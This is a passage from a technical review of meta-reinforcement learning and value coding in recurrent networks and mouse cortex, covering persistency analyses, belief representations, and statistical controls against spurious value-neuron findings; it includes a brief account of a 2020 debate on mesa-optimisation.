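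The sixth simulation, which used two separate LSTMs, gives the claim more support. The critic received rewards and estimated value, and the actor chose actions and received the calculated prediction error in place of the reward. The task offered a safe arm that always gave a reward of 1 and a risky arm that gave a reward of 4 with a probability of either 1/8 or 1/2. To imitate an experiment that blocked dopamine in rats, Wang and Kurth-Nelson subtracted 4 from the actor's error input whenever the risky arm gave a reward. To imitate artificial stimulation, they added 1 whenever it gave none. Although the network's weights were frozen, its preferences shifted much as the rats' had.

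Altering the prediction error changed what this actor learned, so the error is a learning signal for its activity-based learning. But the researchers built the signal and connected it to the actor, so the simulation shows only that a network can learn from an error input, not that training creates an error unit. The altered network also behaved much like the original on the earlier tasks, so the researchers could not have identified from behaviour alone which of the two received the error.

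### The argument over an emergent learning algorithm

In 2020, AI safety researchers argued publicly over what the study implied. Some saw it as evidence for mesa-optimisation, in which training produces a system that is itself an optimiser, possibly with a different objective from the one used in training. They reasoned that if reinforcement learning had created a second reinforcement-learning algorithm inside the network, such optimisers might be common and hard to avoid.

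Sceptics replied that the result follows from basic theory. An agent that can't see which arm is better has to base its choices on what has happened so far. Every good policy for a bandit therefore depends on history, and any training method that finds a good policy will find one that improves within an episode. They accepted calling this learning in the network's activity, but argued that good behaviour reveals little about internal structure, since a network could earn high rewards by following a simple rule. One proposed rule for the Harlow task was to choose the image with the highest recent reward 90 per cent of the time and otherwise choose at random.

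Defenders of the stronger interpretation replied that the network's activity holds sufficient statistics for near-optimal inference. A sufficient statistic summarizes everything in the history that is relevant to the next decision. For two linked arms, it consists of two counts: left wins plus right losses, and left losses plus right wins. After three left wins, a right loss and a left loss, the counts are 4 and 1. If every chance of reward was equally likely at the start, the best estimate for the left arm is $(4+1)/(5+2)$, or about 0.71, regardless of the order of the outcomes.

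These counts can explain some of the unit correlations even if the network computes no prediction error. Each outcome raises one count or the other, depending on the interaction of the last action and the last reward. A unit that correlates with this interaction could therefore represent the latest addition to a count rather than a prediction error. The two possibilities differ after a win that was almost certain, because the count still rises by 1 but the prediction error is close to zero.

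The defenders' argument has a theoretical basis. *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (2019) shows that training a network with memory on many randomly drawn tasks implicitly trains it to do Bayesian inference, and that its memory states come to represent sufficient statistics. *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (2020) tested this on prediction and reinforcement-learning tasks with known optimal solutions. The trained agents' choices were nearly indistinguishable from optimal ones, and an optimal agent's computations could approximately reproduce those of the trained agents. This second result is much stronger evidence about internal structure than correlations with four chosen variables.

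Even so, *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) points out that an agent can act as if it held Bayesian beliefs without computing them internally. A probe could also recover the counts from a network that stored every past outcome separately and never added them up. *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments* (Lambrechts and Bolland, 2022) provides some evidence against such complete storage. A complete record would have kept information about both relevant and irrelevant variables, but as the networks learned to estimate the value of actions, their hidden states came to share more information with beliefs about relevant variables and less with beliefs about irrelevant ones.

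This fits Alver and Precup's belief-state hypothesis, in which the output layer chooses an action based on the LSTM's estimate. *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation* (2025) adds modules that learn to predict future observations, partly so that researchers can compare the network's internal states directly with optimal beliefs. The need for these modules suggests that beliefs may be hard to identify in networks trained only on reward.

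The sceptics were right that frozen weights alone are little evidence of which algorithm a network uses. The evidence about sufficient statistics makes a crude rule, such as choosing the arm that won recently, unlikely in the networks tested, but it supports a running belief at least as much as a set of values corrected by prediction errors. It is also weak evidence for mesa-optimisation, meaning an internal search, because a network can update two counts and choose the arm with the higher estimate without searching.

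### Blocking plasticity in mice

Researchers can freeze an artificial network's weights with a line of code. Hattori, Hedrick and colleagues attempted something similar in mice in *Meta-reinforcement learning via orbitofrontal cortex* (2023). The mice chose between two water spouts by licking left or right. One spout was more likely to receive a new drop of water on each trial, and the better side changed every 60 to 80 trials without warning. Over several weeks, the mice became better at using recent rewards to choose a spout.

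The researchers also trained five recurrent networks on the task, using plain recurrent units instead of LSTMs. Each network's weights changed only between sessions of 500 trials, so any learning from one trial to the next within a session had to come from the network's activity.

Hattori and colleagues used a light-activated protein to block changes at synapses in the orbitofrontal cortex. The protein inhibits CaMKII, an enzyme involved in strengthening connections, so it prevents new strengthening but leaves existing connections intact. They switched it on for three seconds after every choice during 30 training sessions. The treated mice began at the same level as a control group but learned more slowly to use reward history. The neurons' firing rates didn't change, so general damage is an unlikely explanation for the slower learning.

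Another five mice first learned the task with their plasticity intact. Blocking it in alternate sessions then had no detectable effect on their performance, even though they still had to learn which side was better after every switch. This fits the idea that plasticity builds a circuit which then learns through its activity. The experiment is not fully equivalent to freezing a network's weights, because the protein blocked only one form of plasticity in one brain region. Hattori and colleagues acknowledge that other forms could have contributed, including short-term changes in how much neurotransmitter a synapse releases, the kind of change that stored memories in the networks of Masse and colleagues.

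Recordings from the orbitofrontal cortex of mice contained information about the value of the last chosen side, the sum of the two sides' values and the difference between those values. The researchers decoded changes between adjacent trials to reduce spurious correlations from slow drift. Many neurons responded only briefly, but they were most active at different moments and together covered the whole trial, so information about value persisted in the population. During training, the sum and last-choice signals became stronger in the mice, but the difference signal did not. In the artificial networks, all three became stronger.

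The values came from a reinforcement-learning model fitted to behaviour, so decoding them successfully can't establish that the mice or the networks used that model's algorithm. A fitted learning rate can't establish this either, for the same reason.

Hattori and colleagues also silenced the orbitofrontal cortex on about 13 per cent of trials, between one outcome and the next choice. The mice then largely ignored reward history and fell back on a habitual preference for one side. Silencing 30 per cent of an artificial network's units just before a choice also weakened its use of history. In the mice, the effect was mostly gone by the following trials. If activity in the orbitofrontal cortex had been the only store of the learned values, silencing it should have erased them, and the mice would have had to relearn them. The quick recovery suggests that the mice needed the region to use the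 values, but that the values were also stored elsewhere. Hattori and colleagues name other brain regions that may store them.

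## Measuring how long value coding persists between rewards

An animal or network that learns from reward over many trials has to keep its value estimates between one outcome and the next choice. Hattori and Komiyama (2022), in *Context-dependent persistency as a coding mechanism*, measured how steadily neurons in six areas of the mouse cortex encoded value during this interval. They found persistent value coding in one area in particular, and in recurrent networks trained on the same task. They also simulated how value could spread through random connections into networks that do not need it.

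### One task and six areas

The mice chose between two water spouts, as in the plasticity experiments of Hattori and colleagues. On each trial, the two spouts' chances of receiving a new drop were either 60 and 10 per cent or 52.5 and 17.5 per cent. A light came on for 2 or 2.5 seconds, and the mouse had to avoid licking while it was on. A tone then sounded, and the mouse had up to two seconds to choose. The next trial began 5 to 7 seconds later. The mouse therefore had to hold its value estimates for several seconds without new information about the spouts.

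Two of the six areas, the retrosplenial and posterior parietal cortex, are association areas, which combine many kinds of information. Two others help prepare movements, and the last two are the primary areas for touch and vision. Hattori and Komiyama recorded calcium signals from 2,767 to 9,992 neurons per area in expert mice. Because calcium signals can make brief activity look persistent, the researchers first estimated the neurons' firing rates from those signals.

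They fitted a reinforcement-learning model to the mice's choices to estimate the value of each spout, and focused on the difference between the two values, $\Delta Q$, because the choice depends on it. They then regressed each neuron's activity on $\Delta Q$ in successive 200-millisecond bins. The regression also included the upcoming choice, which makes it less likely that a neuron encoding only the next action will be mistaken for a value neuron. Wang and Kurth-Nelson's analysis had left open the possibility of this mistake. All six areas contained more $\Delta Q$ neurons than expected by chance, and the retrosplenial cortex contained the most.

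### The persistency index

The regression gives each neuron a t-value in every bin, which is the estimated effect of $\Delta Q$ divided by its standard error. If a neuron's t-value stays near 4, the neuron carries value persistently, even if its overall activity rises and falls. Hattori and Komiyama calculated the standard deviation of each neuron's t-values over time, from five seconds before the light came on to two seconds after. They added these up across the recorded neurons to get a total, $S$, and compared it with the totals from two rearrangements of the same data:

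$$\text{persistency index} = \frac{S_{\text{shuffled}} - S_{\text{raw}}}{S_{\text{shuffled}} - S_{\text{sorted}}}$$

For the shuffled total, they randomly reassigned the t-values among the neurons in each bin. For the sorted total, they ranked the t-values in each bin and gave the highest to the same neuron every time, the next highest to a second neuron, and so on. An index of 0 means coding is no steadier than chance, and 1 means it is as steady as possible given those t-values.

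For example, suppose three neurons have t-values of 4, 1 and −2 in one bin. If their t-values are the same in the next bin, the index is 1. If the first two neurons swap t-values, the raw total is $1.5 + 1.5 + 0 = 3$. Random shuffles give an average total of 4 and sorting gives 0, so the index is $(4-3)/(4-0) = 0.25$. The index is lower because different neurons carry value in the two bins, even though the population carries it equally well in both.

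The persistence of value coding differs from the decay time of a neuron's activity, which describes all its fluctuations. *Autocorrelation structure at rest predicts value correlates of single neurons* reports that a population in the orbitofrontal cortex used the same code for the value of the chosen option from at least one second before the outcome until one second after it. The code looked strongest in neurons whose resting activity changed slowly, but the difference from the faster neurons was not significant (p = 0.59).

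The index also depends on how strongly a population encodes value. Suppose every neuron in a large population has a constant true t-value, and noise with a standard deviation of 1 changes the measured t-values independently in each bin. The index is about 0.68 if the true values have a standard deviation of 3 across neurons and about 0.29 if they have a standard deviation of 1, although the coding is perfectly steady in both cases. Differences in the index can therefore partly reflect differences in signal strength.

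### Changes with learning and task

The retrosplenial cortex had the highest index of the six areas. Its neurons that encoded $\Delta Q$ in one time bin usually encoded it throughout the trial, while coding in the other areas was less stable. The retrosplenial cortex also had the most value neurons, so signal strength may explain part of its higher index.

Hattori and Komiyama compared recordings from the first six training sessions with recordings from expert mice in four of the areas. The persistency index rose significantly with training in the retrosplenial, posterior parietal and posterior premotor cortex, but not in the other premotor area.

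They also trained nine mice on an alternation task, in which the correct choice was always the opposite of the previous one. The mice reached about 80 per cent correct. This task has the same pauses between trials, but the mouse needs to remember only its last choice, instead of combining outcomes from many trials. In all four areas, neurons' coding of the previous choice was significantly less persistent in the alternation task.

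Hattori and Komiyama conclude that persistency depends on how long the task requires an animal to maintain information. They compared tasks using a regression that included the current and previous choices but not value. A mouse that values the left spout more has probably just chosen it, so some neurons that seemed to encode the previous choice in the value task may have encoded value. The difference in persistency between the tasks could therefore be partly due to which information the neurons encoded, as well as how long they maintained it.

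### Loops stacked along a value axis

Value coding can persist while neurons' activity changes. Individual retrosplenial neurons changed their firing considerably within each trial, yet value stayed readable from the population. To see how, Hattori and Komiyama treated the activity of all the neurons at one moment as a point in a space with one dimension per neuron. The neurons' regression coefficients for $\Delta Q$ together define a direction in this space, the value axis. They then looked at directions at right angles to the axes for value signals and found those along which activity changed most within a trial.

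Before the choice, the points for different trials lay along the value axis in order of $\Delta Q$. Around the time of the tone, the activity left its starting position and moved around a loop. After the outcome, it returned towards that position, but further up or down the value axis. Each value had its own loop, and the loops stacked to form a cylinder. In the touch and visual areas, the paths crossed, so the same value could correspond to different patterns of activity at different times.

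The cylinder makes value easy to read because the cycle and the value occupy separate directions. Suppose that one neuron's activity equals the cycle plus $\Delta Q$, and another's equals the cycle minus $\Delta Q$. If $\Delta Q$ is 0.4, the neurons are at 1.4 and 0.6 when the cycle is at 1, and at 5.4 and 4.6 when it is at 5. Half the difference between them is 0.4 both times, so a downstream network can read $\Delta Q$ with the same two weights throughout the trial.

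The shift after an outcome is a change in stored value, so it could easily be mistaken for a prediction error. Suppose the left spout has a value of 0.5 and the right 0.2, and the mouse chooses left and gets water. With a learning rate of 0.4, the prediction error raises $\Delta Q$ by 0.2. If the unchosen value also decays by a tenth in the model, $\Delta Q$ rises by another 0.02 that does not depend on the error.

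### The same pattern in trained networks

Hattori and Komiyama trained plain recurrent networks to make the same choices as expert mice. The networks received each choice and its outcome one step later, and had to carry this information forward through their activity. With their weights fixed, they adapted to changes in the reward odds and earned rewards at about the same rate as the mice. Other networks learned from a program that knew the hidden odds and always picked the better spout. These networks earned more rewards than the mice but relied on past choices and rewards differently.

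| | Expert mice | Mouse-like networks |
|---|---|---|
| Units | 9,992 neurons in the retrosplenial cortex | 100 recurrent units in each of five networks |
| Sessions in the comparison of behaviour | 82 | 500 |
| Time resolution | 200 milliseconds | 10 steps per trial |
| Source of training | Water rewards | 50,472 choices by expert mice |
| Value coding within a trial | Persistent | Persistent |
| Size of the loop at different values | About constant | Varied |

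Value coding in the mouse-like networks was persistent, as in the retrosplenial cortex. The networks resembled the cortex in the pattern over time but not in the size of the effect, as their t-values were higher because their activity had less noise. Their value coding was tangled before training and gradually formed stacked loops during training. Hattori and Komiyama also repeated the analysis with a value taken from each network's own output instead of the fitted model, and found persistent coding again, in both the mouse-like and the optimal networks.

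They interpret this as evidence that persistent coding suits the task, because they placed no constraints on the networks' activity. But training varied the step at which each choice was due, which may have favoured a steady code, as variable delays did in Orhan and Ma's networks.

The training program adjusted these networks' weights to reduce the mismatch between each choice and the teacher's, as in any task with labelled answers. None of the networks learned from reward prediction errors, so persistent value coding in a trained network is not evidence that such errors shaped its weights.

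### Readable value

Hattori and Komiyama ran further simulations to test whether persistency makes value easier for another network to use. They created artificial populations of 200 neurons, 20 per cent of which carried $\Delta Q$ in each of five time bins. In one population, the same neurons carried it throughout. In others, either different neurons carried it in different bins, or each range of values had its own sequence of active neurons. They then trained recurrent networks to recover $\Delta Q$ from each kind of activity.

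The networks recovered value most accurately from the persistent population, especially when the activity was noisy. With this input, they also performed better after losing connections or units, or after random changes to their weights. This is plausibly because a recurrent network applies the same input weights at every step, so it can give large weights to neurons that always carry value and small weights to the rest. When the neurons carrying value change over time, weights that pick up value in one time bin mostly pick up noise in the next.

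Recordings from the mice gave similar results. Rearranging the neurons' identities to make the coding more persistent improved recovery, and shuffling them made it worse, although neither change altered the amount of value information in any bin. A recurrent autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and then reconstruct its input, also extracted more value information from more persistent activity, though its training never involved value. Persistent value coding is easier for another network to use, but neither simulation tested whether any brain area uses it.

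### Value that leaks

The retrosplenial, posterior parietal and posterior premotor areas had the most persistent value coding. Connection maps show that these areas project mostly to each other and less to the other three areas. Hattori and Komiyama therefore asked whether the weaker value signals elsewhere could simply have spread from these three.

The researchers fed recorded retrosplenial activity into a chain of five recurrent layers with 1,000 units each. All the weights were random and untrained. Each unit had a 20 per cent chance of connecting to any given unit in the next layer. The researchers then ran the same regression and calculated the same index in every layer.

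Value neurons appeared in every layer. Along the chain, their number gradually fell, their coding became less persistent, and the cylinder collapsed into tangled paths. Activity from the posterior parietal and posterior premotor areas gave similar results. With sparser connections between layers, value coding and its persistence fell more steeply.

Random connections pass value on because they rarely cancel it exactly. Suppose a unit receives four inputs. When $\Delta Q$ rises by 1, two of them rise by 1, with weights 0.5 and −0.3, and the other two fall by 1, with weights 0.8 and 0.1. The weighted sum then falls by 0.7, so the unit correlates with value. This sum carries value steadily as long as the inputs do.

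This limits what the persistency index can establish. The simulated layers could not have used value for anything, because they made no choices, learned nothing and sent their activity to nothing that used it. Yet a researcher who recorded only from an early layer would have found many value units with fairly persistent coding. The decline along the chain may also be faster than in other networks. Each unit received random feedback from all the others in its layer, with weights anywhere between −1 and 1, and feedback this strong tends to scramble a signal from step to step. Weaker feedback might let leaked value persist for longer.

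Hattori and Komiyama present leakage as one possible explanation for the spread of value across the cortex, but say its contribution is unknown. They add that leaked information could still be useful where it arrives. *A stable, distributed code for cue value in mouse cortex* also reports widespread value coding. The value of reward-predicting cues could be decoded with similar accuracy in every region sampled, so decoding accuracy alone would be a poor guide to which of those regions used the information.

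Silencing an area is a better test of whether its value coding affects choices. Hattori and Komiyama's group had already found that inactivating the retrosplenial cortex impaired value-based choices, so leakage probably doesn't explain all the value coding there. In an artificial network, a researcher can remove only the value-related part of some units' activity. If the choices stay the same, the network did not depend on the value coding in those units, however persistent it was, though it may have copies elsewhere.

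### Beliefs shaped by a reward error

Networks trained on reward prediction errors can also develop persistent activity that represents neither the errors nor value. Hennig, Romero Pinto and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of belief-like representations through reinforcement learning*, trained recurrent networks to predict reward in tasks adapted from experiments with mice. An odour signalled a reward due 1.2 to 2.8 seconds later. In Task 1 the reward always came, but in Task 2 it was omitted without any signal on 10 per cent of trials.

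An ideal observer in Task 2 would track the probability that a reward was still coming. Just after the odour, this belief is 0.9. If no reward has come by the time half of the expected rewards would have arrived, Bayes' rule lowers it to $0.45/(0.45+0.1)$, or about 0.82. It falls to 0.47 once 90 per cent would have arrived, and to zero after 2.8 seconds. In Task 1 the belief would stay at 1 until the reward came. Doubling the reward would double the value in either task but leave these beliefs unchanged.

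The networks received only the odour and reward signals. Each had 50 gated recurrent units, and a weighted sum of their activity gave the value estimate. At each step, the training program calculated the TD error and used it to adjust all the weights through backpropagation through time, without training the networks explicitly to represent beliefs.

The networks' prediction errors closely matched those of a model that calculated beliefs explicitly. The errors also reproduced a pattern in mouse dopamine recordings, in which later rewards produced smaller responses in Task 1 and larger ones in Task 2. A late reward is more surprising in Task 2 because the animal has begun to conclude that none is coming. But Hennig and colleagues calculated the errors from the value output, so the match isn't evidence that any unit carried them.

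The units carried information about beliefs. The full belief covered 25 possible states, which represented the time since the odour or the last reward. After training, a linear probe explained 61 per cent of the variance in these beliefs in Task 1 and 67 per cent in Task 2, up from 38 and 41 per cent before training. The networks only had to output value, a single number at each step, so they had learned more about the task than that output contained.

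The networks' activity also persisted for about as long as the information was useful. Hennig and colleagues gave each network an odour, then no further input, and counted the steps until its activity returned to its resting state. In Task 2, the last possible reward came 14 steps after the odour, and most networks returned to rest soon after that. Every Task 1 network took longer than every Task 2 network, because Task 1 training never required a network to stop predicting a reward that hadn't arrived.

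In another task, blocks of five trials had either small or large rewards, and only the rewards indicated which kind of block it was. Between trials, the networks' activity settled into a different pattern for each kind of block. Without further input, the two patterns eventually merged, but they stayed apart for longer than any gap between trials in training. The memory only had to outlast the delay, as in Ghazizadeh and Ching's drifting networks.

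Training every weight in these networks with TD errors produced persistent activity that tracked the task's hidden state. Hattori and Komiyama's networks developed persistent value coding after training without any reward error. The content of a persistent representation is therefore weak evidence of which signal trained it.

The networks did not need beliefs to estimate value. Networks with only two units produced nearly the same prediction errors as the belief model, although a linear probe recovered much less information about beliefs from them. Larger networks encoded beliefs more fully but did not need them to estimate value better. A successful probe therefore does not establish that a network's predictions depend on everything the probe can decode.

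Hennig and colleagues also tested networks in which they left the recurrent weights random and trained only the weights that read out value. For some starting weights, these networks estimated value nearly as well as the fully trained ones, and probes could recover beliefs from them too. Their responses to each input were long-lasting and varied enough that a trained readout could combine them into almost any signal. Persistent activity from which a probe can decode value may therefore exist before the network has learned anything about reward.

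The two kinds of network differed more reliably in how long their activity lasted after different inputs. In every fully trained network, activity lasted longer after an odour than after a reward, as the beliefs did. In the random networks that estimated value best, activity lasted about 200 steps after an odour and, on average, just as long after a reward. Researchers can run the same comparison on any recurrent network whose starting weights are still available, and any persistence present before training can't be a result of it.

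## False positives from slow activity and correlated variables

A regression can label a unit as a value unit even when it has nothing to do with reward. Value estimates change slowly over many trials, and so does much of the activity in brains and recurrent networks, so the two can correlate by chance. A unit may also track another variable correlated with value, such as the probability of choosing left. Neuroscientists have argued over how many published value neurons are mistakes of these two kinds, and the controls they developed can be adapted to artificial networks.

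### How two slow series line up

Suppose an agent pulls the same arm eight times and wins every time. With a starting value of 0 and a learning rate of 0.3, its value estimate rises from 0.30 after the first pull to 0.94 after the eighth. Meanwhile, the activity of a unit that receives no information about reward rises by 0.01 per trial. Its correlation with the value estimate is 0.95. An ordinary regression gives a t-value of about 7 and a p-value below 0.001, which should mean that unrelated series correlate this strongly less than once in a thousand tries.

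The p-value is wrong because the calculation treats the eight trials as independent, when the unit's steady drift makes its activity on each trial depend on the trial before. A downward drift would have given a t-value of about −7, which is just as significant, so every steadily drifting unit would pass the test.

Over longer stretches, a common approximation gives the number of independent trials that two unrelated series are really worth. If a fraction $a$ of one series and a fraction $b$ of the other carry over from each trial to the next, then $n$ trials are worth roughly

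$$n_{\text{eff}} \approx n\,\frac{1-ab}{1+ab}$$

With a learning rate of 0.1, a value estimate keeps 90 per cent of its previous value on each trial while the agent keeps pulling the same arm. If a drifting unit keeps 95 per cent of its activity from one trial to the next, 200 trials give about as much evidence of a correlation between the two as 16 independent trials would. An ordinary test treats all 200 trials as independent, so a correlation stronger than about 0.14 in either direction is significant. Unrelated series that change this slowly produce correlations that strong nearly 60 per cent of the time.

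If either fraction is zero, the formula gives the full $n$, so the problem arises only when both series change slowly. Collecting more trials doesn't reduce the share of false positives, because chance correlations shrink but the test's threshold falls at the same rate.

In animals, some of the drift comes from the equipment. The Transmitter's *Nonsense correlations and how to avoid them* gives the example of an electrode that loses a neuron after the first 100 trials. The neuron's activity then seems strongly related to whatever was different about those trials. In artificial networks, an LSTM cell with a forget gate near 1 also changes slowly, as does any unit that tracks how long the episode has lasted.

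### Value neurons where there should be none

Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein (2018), in *Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered*, measured how often these false positives occur in practice. They studied the striatum, a brain region where many researchers had reported neurons that carry action values, the expected reward from each available action. The usual test regresses a neuron's spike counts on the estimated values of two actions and labels it an action-value neuron if exactly one of the two coefficients is significant. With two tests at the 5 per cent level, about 10 per cent of neurons unrelated to either value should pass.

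They simulated a learner that chose between two actions in four blocks of trials. One action produced a reward half the time and the other either 10 or 90 per cent of the time, and a block ended once the learner clearly preferred the better action. They then ran the usual test on several kinds of activity, each time comparing the activity with values from these simulated sessions.

| Activity | What it really followed | Labelled action-value neurons |
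|---|---|---|
| Simulated value neurons | The value of one action | 42% |
| Simulated drifting neurons | A random walk | 42% |
| Monkey motor cortex | An unrelated task | 36% |
| Auditory cortex of anaesthetised rats | An experiment with tones | 23% |
| Rat basal ganglia | A real choice task, but not the simulated one | 43% |

The test labelled drifting neurons as value neurons exactly as often as it correctly identified real ones, most of which it missed because their spiking was noisy. In another simulation, a network learned the task through reward-dependent changes in its neurons' firing rates, without computing action values, and the test labelled 43 per cent of its neurons as value neurons. Any kind of learning produces slow changes in activity, so it can create neurons that the test mislabels as well as real value neurons.

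Several obvious corrections still left too many false positives, including shuffling each neuron's spike counts within blocks and adding its earlier spike counts to the regression. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein also tried repeating every block and excluding neurons that behaved differently the second time, but 18 per cent of the random-walk neurons were still labelled as action-value neurons, compared with the 2 per cent expected by chance. Keeping only the strongest effects doesn't help either, because action values explained more of the variance in the random-walk neurons than in the true value neurons, as Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein report in their published reply to reviewers.

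One test compares a neuron's t-value with the t-values it gets from the action values of other sessions. A t-value of 3, which would normally look convincing, means very little if the neuron also reaches 3 with a fifth of those other sessions. The test labelled random-walk neurons as value neurons at the chance rate and still detected 29 per cent of the simulated value neurons.

The new test was applied to recordings that other researchers had made from 214 neurons in the rat basal ganglia during a choice task. The usual regression, at a stricter threshold of 1 per cent, labelled 32 per cent of these recordings as action-value neurons. The new test labelled 3.6 per cent, when chance alone would give about 2 per cent.

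This seriously weakens the earlier result, but it covers only one dataset. The recordings came from the nucleus accumbens and ventral pallidum, where the original researchers had already reported weak action-value coding. Reviewers also worried that the test could miss a real signal, because it misses about 70 per cent of true value neurons. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein answered that the usual test already misses about 60 per cent, and that they see no way to avoid requiring a neuron to fit its own session better than others. They claim only that nobody had shown that the striatum has action values, not that it lacks them.

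### When policy passes for value

The variables in a choice task are correlated, which would remain a problem even if drift were fully corrected. The sum of the two action values, $Q_1 + Q_2$, roughly measures state value, or how good the situation is overall. In the standard model, their difference, $Q_1 - Q_2$, determines the policy, which is the probability of choosing each action. The choice is a random draw from the policy.

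A regression on $Q_1$ and $Q_2$ fits exactly as well as a regression on their sum and difference, because each pair can be computed from the other. For example, a unit that carries $2Q_1$ also carries the sum plus the difference. No amount of data can distinguish the two descriptions, and a regression that includes all four variables has no unique solution.

Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein showed that correlated variables can produce false positives in the usual test for action-value neurons. They simulated a learner that never estimates values and only adjusts its preference for action 1 after each reward. They gave it neurons whose firing followed the resulting policy, then fitted a value-learning model to its choices, as a researcher unaware of how it learned would have done. The test labelled 38 per cent of the policy neurons as action-value neurons.

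The error comes from treating a non-significant result as evidence of no relationship. A policy neuron responds to both action values, in opposite directions. Suppose each true effect is 1.5 standard errors in size, the significance threshold is 2, and the two estimates vary independently. Each effect then reaches significance about 31 per cent of the time. Both effects are significant in only about 10 per cent of neurons, which the researcher correctly labels as policy neurons. In about 43 per cent, only one effect is significant, so the neuron appears to respond to the value of a single action.

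Adding the animal's choice to the regression barely helped, and 36 per cent of the policy neurons still passed. The choice is a weak measure of the underlying policy, since a 60 per cent preference and a 90 per cent preference usually lead to the same action. Hattori and Komiyama made the same adjustment when they looked for neurons that track the difference between two values, so their persistent value neurons could equally be persistent policy neurons.

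A better experiment can pull some of these variables apart, using the fact that

$$\text{Cov}(Q_1+Q_2,\;Q_1-Q_2)=\text{Var}(Q_1)-\text{Var}(Q_2)$$

If the two action values vary equally, their sum and difference are uncorrelated. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein proposed four contexts, each marked by its own colour and mixed at random from trial to trial:

| Chance of reward, actions 1 and 2 | Value of action 1 | Sum | Difference |
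|---|---|---|---|
| 10% and 50% | 0.1 | 0.6 | −0.4 |
| 90% and 50% | 0.9 | 1.4 | 0.4 |
| 50% and 90% | 0.5 | 1.4 | −0.4 |
| 50% and 10% | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

A policy neuron should respond similarly in the second and fourth contexts, a state-value neuron in the second and third, and a neuron for the value of action 1 in the last two. After the subject has learned the contexts, the researcher regresses activity on the true reward probabilities, which don't drift because the contexts come in random order. Estimated values would drift because they change gradually with learning. Only neurons whose activity varies with both the sum and the difference of the reward probabilities count as action-value neurons. In simulations, 32 per cent of true action-value neurons passed this test, as did 5 per cent of policy neurons and 0.2 per cent of random-walk neurons.

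A neuron that carries $Q_1$ plus a tenth of $Q_2$ would pass even this test, and whether to call it an action-value neuron is a choice of definition. The design also assumes that choices depend on the difference between values. A reviewer of Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein's paper pointed out that they may depend on the ratio instead. In that case, a subject would choose the larger reward equally often whether the rewards were 8 and 2 or 4 and 1, and a researcher could compare the two cases to see the effect of doubling every value while the policy stays the same.

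### The 2021 reply

In *Robust and distributed neural representation of action values*, Shin, Jang and colleagues (2021) reanalysed their earlier recordings to see whether they would still find action-value signals. The recordings came from eight brain areas, including three parts of the striatum, in 27 rats that chose between two arms of a maze over 383 sessions. About 2,600 neurons fired enough to be included in the action-value analysis.

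They first checked their tests on simulated neurons whose activity drifted but had no connection to value. The ordinary regression labelled more than 10 per cent of them as value-related, against a chance rate of 5 per cent. Four other tests stayed at about 5 per cent. These included Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein's comparison with other sessions and the pseudosession test, which replaces the other sessions with artificial ones generated by a model of the same rat in the same block structure.

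The remaining two tests make artificial neurons instead. They split a neuron's activity into waves of different frequencies, shift each wave by a random amount and add them up again. The result drifts as much as the original, but at unrelated times. If the real neuron fits the rat's action values much better than a thousand of these copies do, drift is unlikely to explain the fit.

The pseudosession test and both wave-shifting tests detected more action-value neurons than expected by chance in every area except the dorsolateral striatum. The comparison with other sessions detected fewer of these neurons, but still more than chance in several areas, including the orbitofrontal cortex, the hippocampus and parts of the striatum. Signals for the value of the chosen action, measured around the outcome, passed every test in every area.

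Shin and colleagues think the comparison with other sessions was too strict for their data. The better arm switched sides at the start of every block, and blocks lasted about 40 trials, so the values in any two sessions tended either to match or to mirror each other. The activity of a true value neuron would therefore fit the values from many of the wrong sessions too. Their objection is fair and applies to any experiment with a regular schedule.

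The reply makes it hard to believe that drift explains all action-value signals, but it doesn't overturn the 3.6 per cent figure, which came from different recordings. The reliability of its tests also depends on how realistic the simulated neurons used to check them were. In those neurons, each trial kept 80 per cent of the previous trial's underlying activity, so only about a tenth remained after ten trials, whereas a random walk keeps all of it. That probably explains why adding earlier spike counts to the regression worked in this check but had failed for Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein. In the published reviews of Shin and colleagues' paper, reviewers asked for simulated neurons with more realistic drift, and the researchers reported that they could not build a model that reproduced it.

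Whether these neurons encode policy is less settled. Depending on the brain area, between 26 and 63 per cent of the rats' action-value neurons also followed the sum of the two values, and between 13 and 43 per cent followed the difference. The sum was the stronger signal in all eight areas, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that these were actually policy neurons. Shin and colleagues conclude that most neurons carry a mixture of signals.

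But the sum can also be confused with other variables. In the simpler of the rats' two tasks, the two reward probabilities added up to 0.84 in every block, so the estimated sum could change only with the rat's recent luck and choices. A neuron that tracked how well things had been going, or how motivated the rat was, would therefore have tracked the sum as well.

One reviewer said it was formally impossible to tell whether a neuron represents one of these variables or a combination of the others. Shin and colleagues agreed that simple linear regression can't adequately sort individual neurons into such types, and kept the analysis only to answer the 2018 paper. Both sides therefore more or less accept that a significant regression on action value doesn't identify an action-value neuron.

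### Adapting the controls to trained networks

Researchers can apply the same neuroscience controls to artificial networks, where some of them are easier to use. The error rates above come from spiking neurons and simulated animals, so researchers should measure them again in artificial networks, using units known to have no connection to value.

Comparing each unit with values from other episodes is simple when the weights are frozen, because the researcher can run as many episodes as needed. With $N$ other episodes, the smallest possible p-value is about $1/(N+1)$, so a network of 48 units, with a threshold of 0.05 divided by 48, needs about a thousand other episodes, whereas Shin and colleagues had 382 other sessions. The odds should change at random times, or the episodes will resemble each other as the rats' sessions did.

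Starting the network from the same state in every episode, with newly drawn odds, also avoids drift altogether. Activity at trial 50 of one episode is then independent of activity at trial 50 of the next, so 500 episodes give 500 independent samples and ordinary regression works. Wang and Kurth-Nelson's second volatility analysis used this approach.

Researchers can also redraw the schedule of reward odds many times and test whether a unit's activity fits the real schedule better than the redrawn ones. In *Nonsense correlations in neuroscience*, Harris (2020) simulated slowly drifting signals and got the best results from this method and from comparing sessions. Redrawing the schedule needs more care if the agent's choices affect it, for example because a block ends when the agent does well. *Conditional Randomization Tests for Behavioral and Neural Time Series* (Harris and Miller, 2023)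 describes exact tests for this situation.

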